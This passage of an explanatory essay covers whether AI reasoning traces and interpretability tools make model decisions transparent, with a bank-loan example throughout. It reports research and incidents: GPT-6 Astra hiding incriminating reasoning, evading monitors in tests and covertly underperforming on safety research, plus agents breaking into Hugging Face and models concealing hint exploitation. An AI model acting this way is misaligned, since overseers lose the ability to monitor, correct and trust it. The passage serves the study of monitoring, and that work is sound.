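| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

The two methods disagree because they measure different things. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any trace with a phrase like "the professor believes", and a panel of three models voted on the rest. For the professor hint, the first method counted 53.9% of traces as faithful and the second 97.3%. Presumably many traces mentioned the professor but then argued for the answer on other grounds. If a trace at the bank mentioned the manager's opinion in passing and then argued for refusal based on the applicant's debts, the officer would probably conclude that the debts were the reason for the refusal.

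DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company may have updated the model between the two studies. Neither figure is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1, so a bank shouldn't choose a model by comparing rates from separate studies. Model size made little difference within Young's test. QwQ and the larger OLMo model both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

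Acknowledgement rates varied widely with the kind of hint. By Sonnet's judgement, traces acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but the model's supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Young also describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints in its traces, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Readers who find that traces reliably disclose one kind of influence therefore can't assume that they disclose another as reliably.

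A hint test can only detect when a trace omits something that researchers planted. A model's traces may mention every professor named in the hints and still omit a branch code that affected the decision. The bank could test for this by resubmitting the form with a different branch code. If the decision changes and neither trace mentions the branch, the traces are unfaithful on that point.

### What gets from the trace into the answer

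Most people never see the trace, so it also matters how much of its content appears in the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and visible answers of the same 12 models separately for words connected with the hint. In cases where a model had followed a hint, such words appeared only in the trace 55.4% of the time, in both the trace and the answer 32.4% of the time, in neither 11.8% of the time, and only in the answer 0.5% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the words appeared in 93% of traces but in none of 819 answers.

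The data don't establish that the models were suppressing what they knew, which is how Young describes this elsewhere. The prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask them to say what had influenced them. The keywords also included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long trace for reasons unrelated to a hint. Still, someone who saw only the answers would have had no sign of the hint in about two thirds of the cases. A summary of the trace might reveal the hint more often than the answer does, but the only way to find out is to compare the summary with the trace.

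### Altering a step

Researchers can also edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes and reworded them. The answers depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others, and they tended to depend on it less in larger, more capable models.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a model's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, for example by changing a 2 to a 7. They deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. The model could carry on as if the mistake weren't there, point out the mistake and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often three small models followed the mistake, with their ordinary accuracy on the same kind of question in brackets.

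| Model | School maths problems | Exam questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (7B) | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed mistakes in the trace more often on tasks that were harder for them. On school maths problems, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite a false number in the trace, so the trace had little effect on its answer. On multi-step arithmetic, the same kind of false number led it to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the output of a reasoning model, fits this pattern less well. It followed mistakes in school maths slightly more often than Gemma did, but on exam questions and hard reasoning tasks it followed them much less often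 than either Gemma or Llama.

Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of mistake. That understates the effect of the kind of mistake, at least for arithmetic. In the multi-step problems, a false number misled Gemma 64.5% of the time, compared with only 18.6% for a misleading sentence. Some of the paper's labels are also doubtful. Two people who checked a random sample found that Gemma had followed the mistake in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, where the labels gave 44%. They found 15% for exam questions and zero for school maths, so the three types of question stay in the same order but the differences between them are smaller.

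The test measures whether the trace affects the answer, which is only part of faithfulness. An accountant who notices that somebody has changed a figure in her notes will still use the right figure, but her notes may have been an honest record of her work before the change. Jia and Mu accept this. A trace can also determine the answer and still fail to mention the professor.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

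If a model reaches its decision before it starts writing, its internal values may contain signs of that decision. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, which is a small classifier, to predict the model's final answer from its internal values, and applied it at every point in the written reasoning. They also interrupted the model at various points to make it answer at once, and had another language model read the text so far and report whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

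On fairly easy exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the first lines, long before a reader of the text could tell the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. This difference between easy and hard questions was largest for DeepSeek-R1. On some of the hard questions, the probe could also detect GPT-OSS-120B's answer before it was clear from the text.

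One easy question asked what "New World Order" had meant. The probe gave over 90% to option B before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. Another question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. When the model's reasoning reached the difference between the versions, the text and the probe's prediction both changed.

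Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of trace performative. The word may be a little unfair, since a careful student who is 90% sure of an answer also checks the other options, even though the check usually changes nothing. The trace is misleading because it presents the question as open, as the student's work would be if she wrote it up that way. An officer who read two pages of balanced deliberation about an applicant would think the decision had been close, when the model might have been nearly certain from the start.

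The trace's moments of doubt carry some information. According to the paper's abstract, changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the paper's figures show a weaker pattern. For DeepSeek-R1 on the exam questions, about 2% of steps were changes of mind, sudden realisations or second thoughts when the probe's confidence had been high throughout, compared with 4.5% otherwise. The researchers also found no consistent link between when the text changed direction and when the probe's reading did.

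### Which steps mattered

Even when a trace does affect the answer, a reader has to work out which of its hundreds of steps made the difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for mathematics problems. They made the model continue 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is

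A = P(same answer, given the trace up to and including the step) − P(same answer, given the trace before it)

In one geometry problem, two steps of a language model's reasoning began almost identically. The first was about a possible error in the problem's setup, and it made no difference to the chance of reaching the final answer. The second was about a possible error in the coordinates of a point. It raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, because the coordinates did contain a wrong sign.

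Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could pick out the important steps by reading the text. Only 1.8% of steps changed the odds by more than ten points. Without special training, even the best reader did far worse than the measurements allowed. Training helped, but mainly with wrong solutions. When a trained reader picked the 0.5% of steps it rated most important, 55 to 60% of its picks were correct for solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8 to 16% were correct for solutions that ended in a right one.

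All the readers in this experiment were programs. People might do better, though it is hard to see what they would notice that a trained model missed. Most of the traces came from a very small model with its long reasoning switched off. A necessary step can also score zero. If a model would always write a certain line of working at that point, writing it doesn't change the odds, but leaving it out might ruin the answer. So the measure identifies steps that change the odds, and a trace without any may still be useful.

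The same measure can be applied to the hint test. Du and colleagues showed a model 100 stories about moral conflicts, with and without a hint suggesting that the story's author had done nothing wrong. The model reached that verdict in 37% of cases without the hint and 95% with it. The share of traces containing at least one turning point fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. With the hint, the outcome was mostly settled before the reasoning began, whether or not the trace mentioned the hint.

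### When the model has to write things down

Three different methods (altering steps in the trace, probing the model's activations and repeatedly continuing a partial trace) show that a model's answer depends more on its trace when the task is hard. How hard a task is varies by model. One model may need written reasoning to solve a problem that its successor can solve without it, yet the successor's trace may look just as thorough.

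Loan decisions are probably among the easier tasks for a language model. An application form has perhaps 20 fields, and a capable model might form a strong leaning as soon as it has read them. If so, the written reasoning behind a refusal is the kind that researchers have found least informative, even though it is the kind a bank would like to show customers. This is a guess based on exam questions, because nobody has run these tests on loan decisions.

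The same finding is encouraging for other purposes. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025), and researchers at the evaluation group METR, argue that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If a task takes more steps than the network can carry out between one word and the next, the model has to write intermediate steps in the trace, where a reader can see them. The worst things an AI agent might do, such as a long, complicated fraud, probably require this kind of reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues argued in the same year that a trace can be very informative about misbehaviour without being fully faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

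These researchers care about monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect a given behaviour. A trace can be monitorable without being faithful, because it only has to contain enough clues for the reader's purpose. Suppose a model's traces give a confused account of how it weighs income against debt, but mention the branch code whenever it affects the outcome. An auditor could still use these unfaithful traces to detect misuse of branch codes. If another model's traces were accurate in every sentence but never mentioned the branch code, even when it affected the outcome, they would look faithful but wouldn't help the auditor.

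A low score on the hint test also matters more when a trace has to explain one decision than when it is used to monitor many. Suppose a model mentions the branch code in only a quarter of the refusals that depended on it. One of these applicants who reads her own trace has a 75% chance of finding no mention of the code. But a bank analyst who reads ten such traces has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94% chance of finding at least one mention, which is enough to start an inquiry.

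Reading more traces works only if the omissions are more or less random, and won't help much if a model systematically leaves out one kind of influence. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where the models could earn rewards by exploiting hints, and the models mentioned this in their traces less than 2% of the time. At that rate, an analyst who reads ten traces has at most an 18% chance of seeing it mentioned even once.

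Jia and Mu are more pessimistic. They argue that on easy tasks the trace contains no useful information, while on hard tasks the model follows a wrong step to its conclusion before any monitor can intervene. The argument about hard tasks applies to an agent that acts as it reasons, but not to a bank that can hold its letters until the next morning, because a monitor can then read the whole trace before the answer takes effect.

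### Software that reads the reasoning

People don't have time to read every trace. If each trace runs to 2,000 words, the bank's 400 refusals a day produce 800,000 words, which would take an officer reading 240 words a minute more than 55 hours. Companies therefore use programs, usually other language models, to read them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company added automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use its GPT-6 Astra model with tools, such as for running code or browsing. For use inside the company, it monitors the model's full records, including the chains of thought.

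When one program monitors another's written reasoning, the reasoning is transparent, but normally no person sees it or the monitor's verdict. Whether there is any human oversight depends on what happens when the monitor flags something. If the flag goes to an employee who can stop the model, she is on the loop, but only for the cases the monitor flags. If the software blocks the action automatically, people have set a limit in advance, which, like other such limits, covers only what they thought to look for. If the flag goes into a log that nobody opens, there is no human oversight.

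Written reasoning can still help people reconstruct an incident it didn't prevent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research investigated. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the reasoning traces, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

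A monitor is also limited by the text it reads. The programs in Du's experiment mostly failed to identify the steps that led to a right answer. Noticing that a trace mentions a stolen answer key is much easier, so their failure doesn't mean that monitors fail at this too. But it suggests that a monitor will be better at spotting suspicious statements than at working out why a model acted as it did.

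### GPT-6 Astra and shorter traces

In early 2026, OpenAI thought models had little ability to deliberately control their reasoning traces, and it saw this as good, as the title of its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* indicates. Its researchers had given models instructions about the trace, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 0.3% of the time in long traces, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. An earlier model, told not to write "XOR", wrote it several times, noted the mistake and then wrote it four more times.

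When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said in its safety overview that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its concerns rest largely on tests of this sort, and that Astra broke fewer safety and security restrictions overall. But the more detailed system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease on the company's standard evaluations of monitorability.

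OpenAI's good and bad news are harder to separate than the overview suggests. In a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which is one piece of evidence that it behaves better. But if the flagging system relied partly on traces, and Astra's traces contain less incriminating information, some of the difference could come from misbehaviour it missed. OpenAI's other evaluations may rule this out, but the number of flags alone can't rule it out.

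Astra's design may be part of the reason. News reports claimed that it uses a looped architecture, in which a network passes its internal values through the same layers several times before writing anything, so it can do more of the work without text. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until no reasoning appeared in words. Tomek Korbak and colleagues had warned of this danger in 2025. They also warned that developers could damage traces by rewarding only the final answer, by training the trace to look good, or by training the answer to please people, since the same parameters produce both the answer and the trace.

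According to Inc. Russia, a later OpenAI study attributes the decline between GPT-5 and Astra to growing ability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power. The study also mentions a possible remedy, which is to use a smaller model that writes a long trace. Such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes a short trace, and it is easier to monitor. But it needs more computing time for each answer, so a company that handles millions of requests would have to decide that the monitoring was worth the money.

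OpenAI has since reported that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at avoiding detection in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. Its researchers also noticed Astra doing poor work on safety research, for example by abandoning solutions that worked. In most of these sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform and the monitors raised no alarm, according to the company's account in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. One OpenAI researcher thinks the model may have just found the tasks dubious, and says there is no evidence of a strategy. The researchers confirmed the problem by giving Astra matched tasks described as either capabilities research or safety research. It met about 16% of the hidden requirements in the capabilities version and about 10% in the safety version.

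## Whether reading a model's internal states gives transparency

OpenAI's monitors found nothing in most of Astra's traces to explain its poor work on safety research. But a network has to compute its answer even if it writes down no reasons, and people with full access to the network can record that computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the recorded numbers do, instead of asking the model to explain itself. The probes that detected an answer before it appeared in the trace are a simple version of this, because each probe looks for one thing. Researchers use other methods to try to follow the whole computation from input to output.

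### Activations, features and circuits

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a network computes while it processes a particular input. In a network that assesses loan applications, the parameters stay the same from one application to the next, but the activations change.

Single units are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. Researchers therefore look for patterns across units. They call a pattern a feature if it becomes active for something specific, ideally something people can recognise, like Texas or a number ending in 6. (In feature attribution, a feature is instead part of the input, such as the applicant's income.) A circuit is a group of features that interact to produce part of an output.

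In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated ones for California instead, it answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently used the state to find the capital, although it never wrote the state's name.

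### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how it got this, it described the method schools teach, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

The researchers found two calculations running side by side. One was a rough estimate, in which features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. (The labels are approximate, so they don't add up exactly.) The other dealt only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

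The model's account was partly right, since it did use a memorised sum of 6 and 9. But nothing in the two calculations corresponds to carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training, in which the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to do arithmetic by a different process.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* how they found these calculations. They trained a replacement for part of the network to reproduce that part's outputs while using as few features at a time as possible. Their largest replacement for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). For a given prompt, they then added a correction for everything the replacement got wrong, so that the final output matched the original network's exactly.

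Next they calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the earlier feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the later feature t. A feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 3 contributes 6, and one with an activation of 4 and a connection of −1 contributes −4. If these are the only two, the later feature receives a total of 2 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

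An attribution graph shows features as points and these contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points and arrows with the least effect on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. People then label the remaining features, mainly by reading examples of text that activate them, and group similar ones.

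The replacement is a second model, of the kind Rudin distrusts, and it could reach the same answers as Haiku by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph on Haiku itself by reversing groups of features, setting each feature to the negative of its normal value. When they reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, the rough estimate stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as it would if both last digits were 9, since 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the division into two calculations, but not a theory exact enough to predict every digit.

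More surprisingly, the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active in text with no visible sum, when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To supply the year, the model in effect had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. What they had learned about the feature from simple sums correctly predicted its effect on the citation.

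### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including addition. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

One large omission is attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. The method takes the attention pattern for each prompt as given, so a graph can show what information moved but not why. For example, when the researchers asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

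The corrections are another gap, because they appear in the graph as points that influence other points but have no label or origin. When the researchers scrambled the letters in a request for malicious software, almost every point on the scrambled words was a correction, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. This is unfortunate because an overseer is most likely to need help with strange inputs.

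The graph also shows only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a name is familiar. If Haiku makes up facts about an unfamiliar person, part of the reason may be that the "can't answer" features were inactive, and the graph would omit them. The researchers found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about a made-up Michael Batkin, but they first had to suspect what was missing.

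Finally, people sometimes mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues first thought, from text examples alone, that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active for any sum ending in 5. They corrected this by plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A label such as "unreliable borrower" can't be checked this way, because nobody can test the feature on every possible borrower.

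### Putting internal states into words

Labelling features by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to train models to translate internal states into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two modified copies of the model under study. One copy writes a few short phrases about an activation. The other tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases alone, completing what Anthropic calls a round trip.

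Training rewards the pair for reducing

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. This goal doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation. The researchers encouraged readable text by starting the writing copy on summaries of ordinary passages, and by penalising it for drifting too far from that style. According to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals, at a single layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

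The method has helped developers find a fault in training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. The translated activations showed the same assumption, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

In another experiment, the model was writing a rhyming couplet. The text describing its state at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" about half the time.

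A different method reads activations as lists of single words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 as the Jacobian lens. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, give its formula:

J(ℓ) = average over t of Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and word t, L is the last layer, and the sum runs over word t and all later words t′. Each term measures how much a small change at layer ℓ would change the last layer. Researchers average this over a large collection of ordinary text. They then multiply J(ℓ) by an activation and apply the model's usual last step, which turns activations into probabilities for words. The result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more disposed to use, immediately or later. J-space is the collection of internal directions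 that correspond to these words.

Anthropic reports that patterns in J-space affect what the model does and that the model can use them flexibly. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can go on to the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Much of the computation therefore happens outside J-space. Suppose a bank's model had learned to mark down a certain branch code as automatically as it follows grammar. The code might never show up in J-space, so an auditor couldn't take its absence as evidence that the model didn't use it.

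Wang and colleagues used such readings to detect unfaithful chains of thought. Across five datasets, their classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights faithful and unfaithful traces equally, averaged 0.749 for one model and 0.737 for another. The best competing methods scored 0.655 and 0.644, and random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier is an improvement, but it still misjudges about one trace in four, so it can't settle a dispute over a single refusal.

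### Naming a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that the round trip tests the wrong thing, because the second copy can rebuild an activation from any account that identifies it, even if the account is wrong about what the activation does.

A translation of a model's internal state might list apologetic words that go with the state, such as "sorry", and then claim that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The second copy of the model may need only the word list to rebuild the activation. If so, the translation would score equally well without the claim, or with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the claim does affect the score, it does so by changing how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, and a false claim can also bring it closer.

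Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from the translations and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the topic did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The score is therefore correlated with truth to some extent, at least for claims about the input. Šekrst and Geld reply that one would expect this if the score rewards closeness, and that the researchers tested no claims about the model's own processing. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, although an objective that penalized falsehood should have reduced it.

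The objection is a convincing reason not to treat a good score as proof that an explanation is true, but the translations can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes in them and confirming any finding by another method, as they did in their case studies. If a translation suggested that the bank's model was relying on the branch code, an analyst could test this by changing the code on a few hundred forms.

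Šekrst and Geld's more serious worry is about claims that researchers can't check directly, such as the claim that a model believes someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic and found that the translations mentioned testing less often. But the result could be the same if the model's internal state reflected only how artificial a prompt looked.

### Asking the model what it is doing

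If models could report accurately on their own activations, nobody would need to train a translator. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for calling such a report introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way the input alone can't account for, and the model must represent those states as its own, not just react to them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could be right every time without meeting the second condition.

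Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a score computed from the model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new sentences. The model did well, apparently by consulting its activations. Singh's team trained a simple classifier on representations of the words from before any layer had processed them, and it did as well or better. When they scrambled the labels that defined one such score, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common group.

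In another experiment, in 2025, Jack Lindsey added the pattern for a concept directly to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything, which they sometimes did. Singh and colleagues tried the same idea on four open-weight models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with its activations left unaltered. The models often reported tampering in that condition too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. They seem to have detected that something was unusual, not that someone had altered their activations. This may not apply to the Claude models, whose activations outsiders can't access to run the same test.

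Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got an even more negative result. He altered the internal states of eight open-weight models, with up to 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. He also asked in runs he had left untouched. Based on the models' answers, an altered run scored higher than an untouched one 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than guessing. Yet a simple probe detected the change from the same activations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, so the activations contained information that the models' answers didn't convey. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes got all 200 test cases right.

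Training can also teach a model to report its own behaviour accurately. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The training examples described the model's behaviour before this training, but some of its ordinary answers changed during training despite a penalty for changing them. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements, and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. None of its training examples were based on the new behaviour, so it wasn't just repeating them.

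The researchers also copied activations from one prompt into another at many points in the network. Copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 for a model trained without the penalty, which described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. In the model trained with the penalty, answers and explanations apparently came to rely on some of the same internal states.

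*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes a model that learned to explain itself without any training in explanation. The researchers gave 100 fictional characters random preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa minds noise and price when choosing a washing machine, and trained a model with 32 billion parameters to choose for the characters. They then asked it how much weight each consideration had. Early on, the model chose well, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. After more training, its choices had improved a little and the correlation had risen to 0.83.

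However, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also chose well but ended up with negative correlations. A list of weights looks much the same whether it is right or wrong, so Atkinson and colleagues looked for a difference inside the models. They measured which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for reporting, and how similar the two sets were. The average similarity was 0.34 for 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that did not. A check like this doesn't require anyone to believe or read the report.

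These results are compatible with the sceptical ones because the studies looked at different abilities. Guo and Atkinson showed that some models can learn to describe certain aspects of their behaviour, while Singh and Ferrara tested whether models can detect events in their activations without being trained to. Describing behaviour is the more modest ability, but a bank could make good use of it. For example, if its model's output included the claim that an applicant would have succeeded at another branch, an officer could check this by resubmitting the form for that branch.

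### Too large to follow, or too short to trust

If these methods describe a large network in enough detail to be faithful, the description may be too long for anyone to follow. A shorter translation may be wrong, so somebody has to check it, and if the only check is another description, that will need checking too.

Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph for one prompt to different sizes and calculated a completeness score for each. The score measures how far the graph accounts for the inputs to its most important points, so comparing the scores shows how much a shorter description loses.

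| Points in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even the largest of these graphs is incomplete, and it covers a single step in writing an acronym. A 2,000-word trace about a loan refusal would need at least 2,000 graphs. If a specialist spent an hour on each, studying them all would take a year of full-time work.

Transparency requires knowing enough about how the model works to predict what it would do in changed cases, not having a complete description. The account of how Haiku adds, by combining a rough estimate with a last digit, fits into one sentence and leaves out nearly everything Haiku computes. Yet it was enough to predict correctly which part of the answer would change when the researchers interfered with each calculation. A short description can be faithful about one aspect of a model, and people who ask a narrow question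 may not need more. The risk is that it leaves out something important they didn't think to ask about.

An analyst can test a translation of a model's internal states by intervening on the model, so she doesn't need an endless series of further translations to check it. Suppose a translation suggests that a state in a bank's model represents a poor neighbourhood, but she suspects that it represents low savings. Because the two go together in most old applications, she can write new ones that combine high savings with poor neighbourhoods and low savings with rich ones, and see which activate the state. Then she can suppress the state and see whose refusals turn into approvals. If only the applicants from poor neighbourhoods are affected, the translation has passed a test that could have shown it to be wrong.

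These tests have limits. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once, at whichever layers had the largest effect. Their graphs predicted the effects fairly well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later. The analyst also needs a competing description that predicts a different result. That is easy to invent for neighbourhoods and savings, but much harder for a hidden aim, because a capable model might behave the same way with or without the aim until some rare situation arises.

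So far, researchers can confirm that a method has found a model's hidden aim only when researchers planted that aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring system and conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor with access to translations of the model's activations identified the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, which auditors using earlier tools had not done. This result is encouraging, but with a commercial model nobody would know the right answer in advance.

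### Who could use the results

Most of this work requires specialists with access to the network's activations. If the bank rents its model through an online service, only the supplier can trace a circuit or suppress a feature, so the bank must either trust the supplier's account or insist on an outside examiner.

Natural language autoencoders translate a model's internal states into plain English, which takes no special skill to read. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability research, lets people try them, but visitors have no easy way to tell which phrases are true of the model. A loan officer with 72 seconds for each file would have the same problem, and the fluent text might only make him more confident.

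People without specialist training can still use a finding that specialists have tested. If specialists establish that the model gives lower scores to applications from a certain branch, and that suppressing one feature stops this, they can report it in a sentence along with the number of forms they tried. A compliance officer can then order a change to the model without seeing a graph. An auditor can repeat the part of the test that only requires changing branch codes and resubmitting forms. An applicant who was refused can cite the finding in her complaint, although she would also need to show that it applied to her own refusal.
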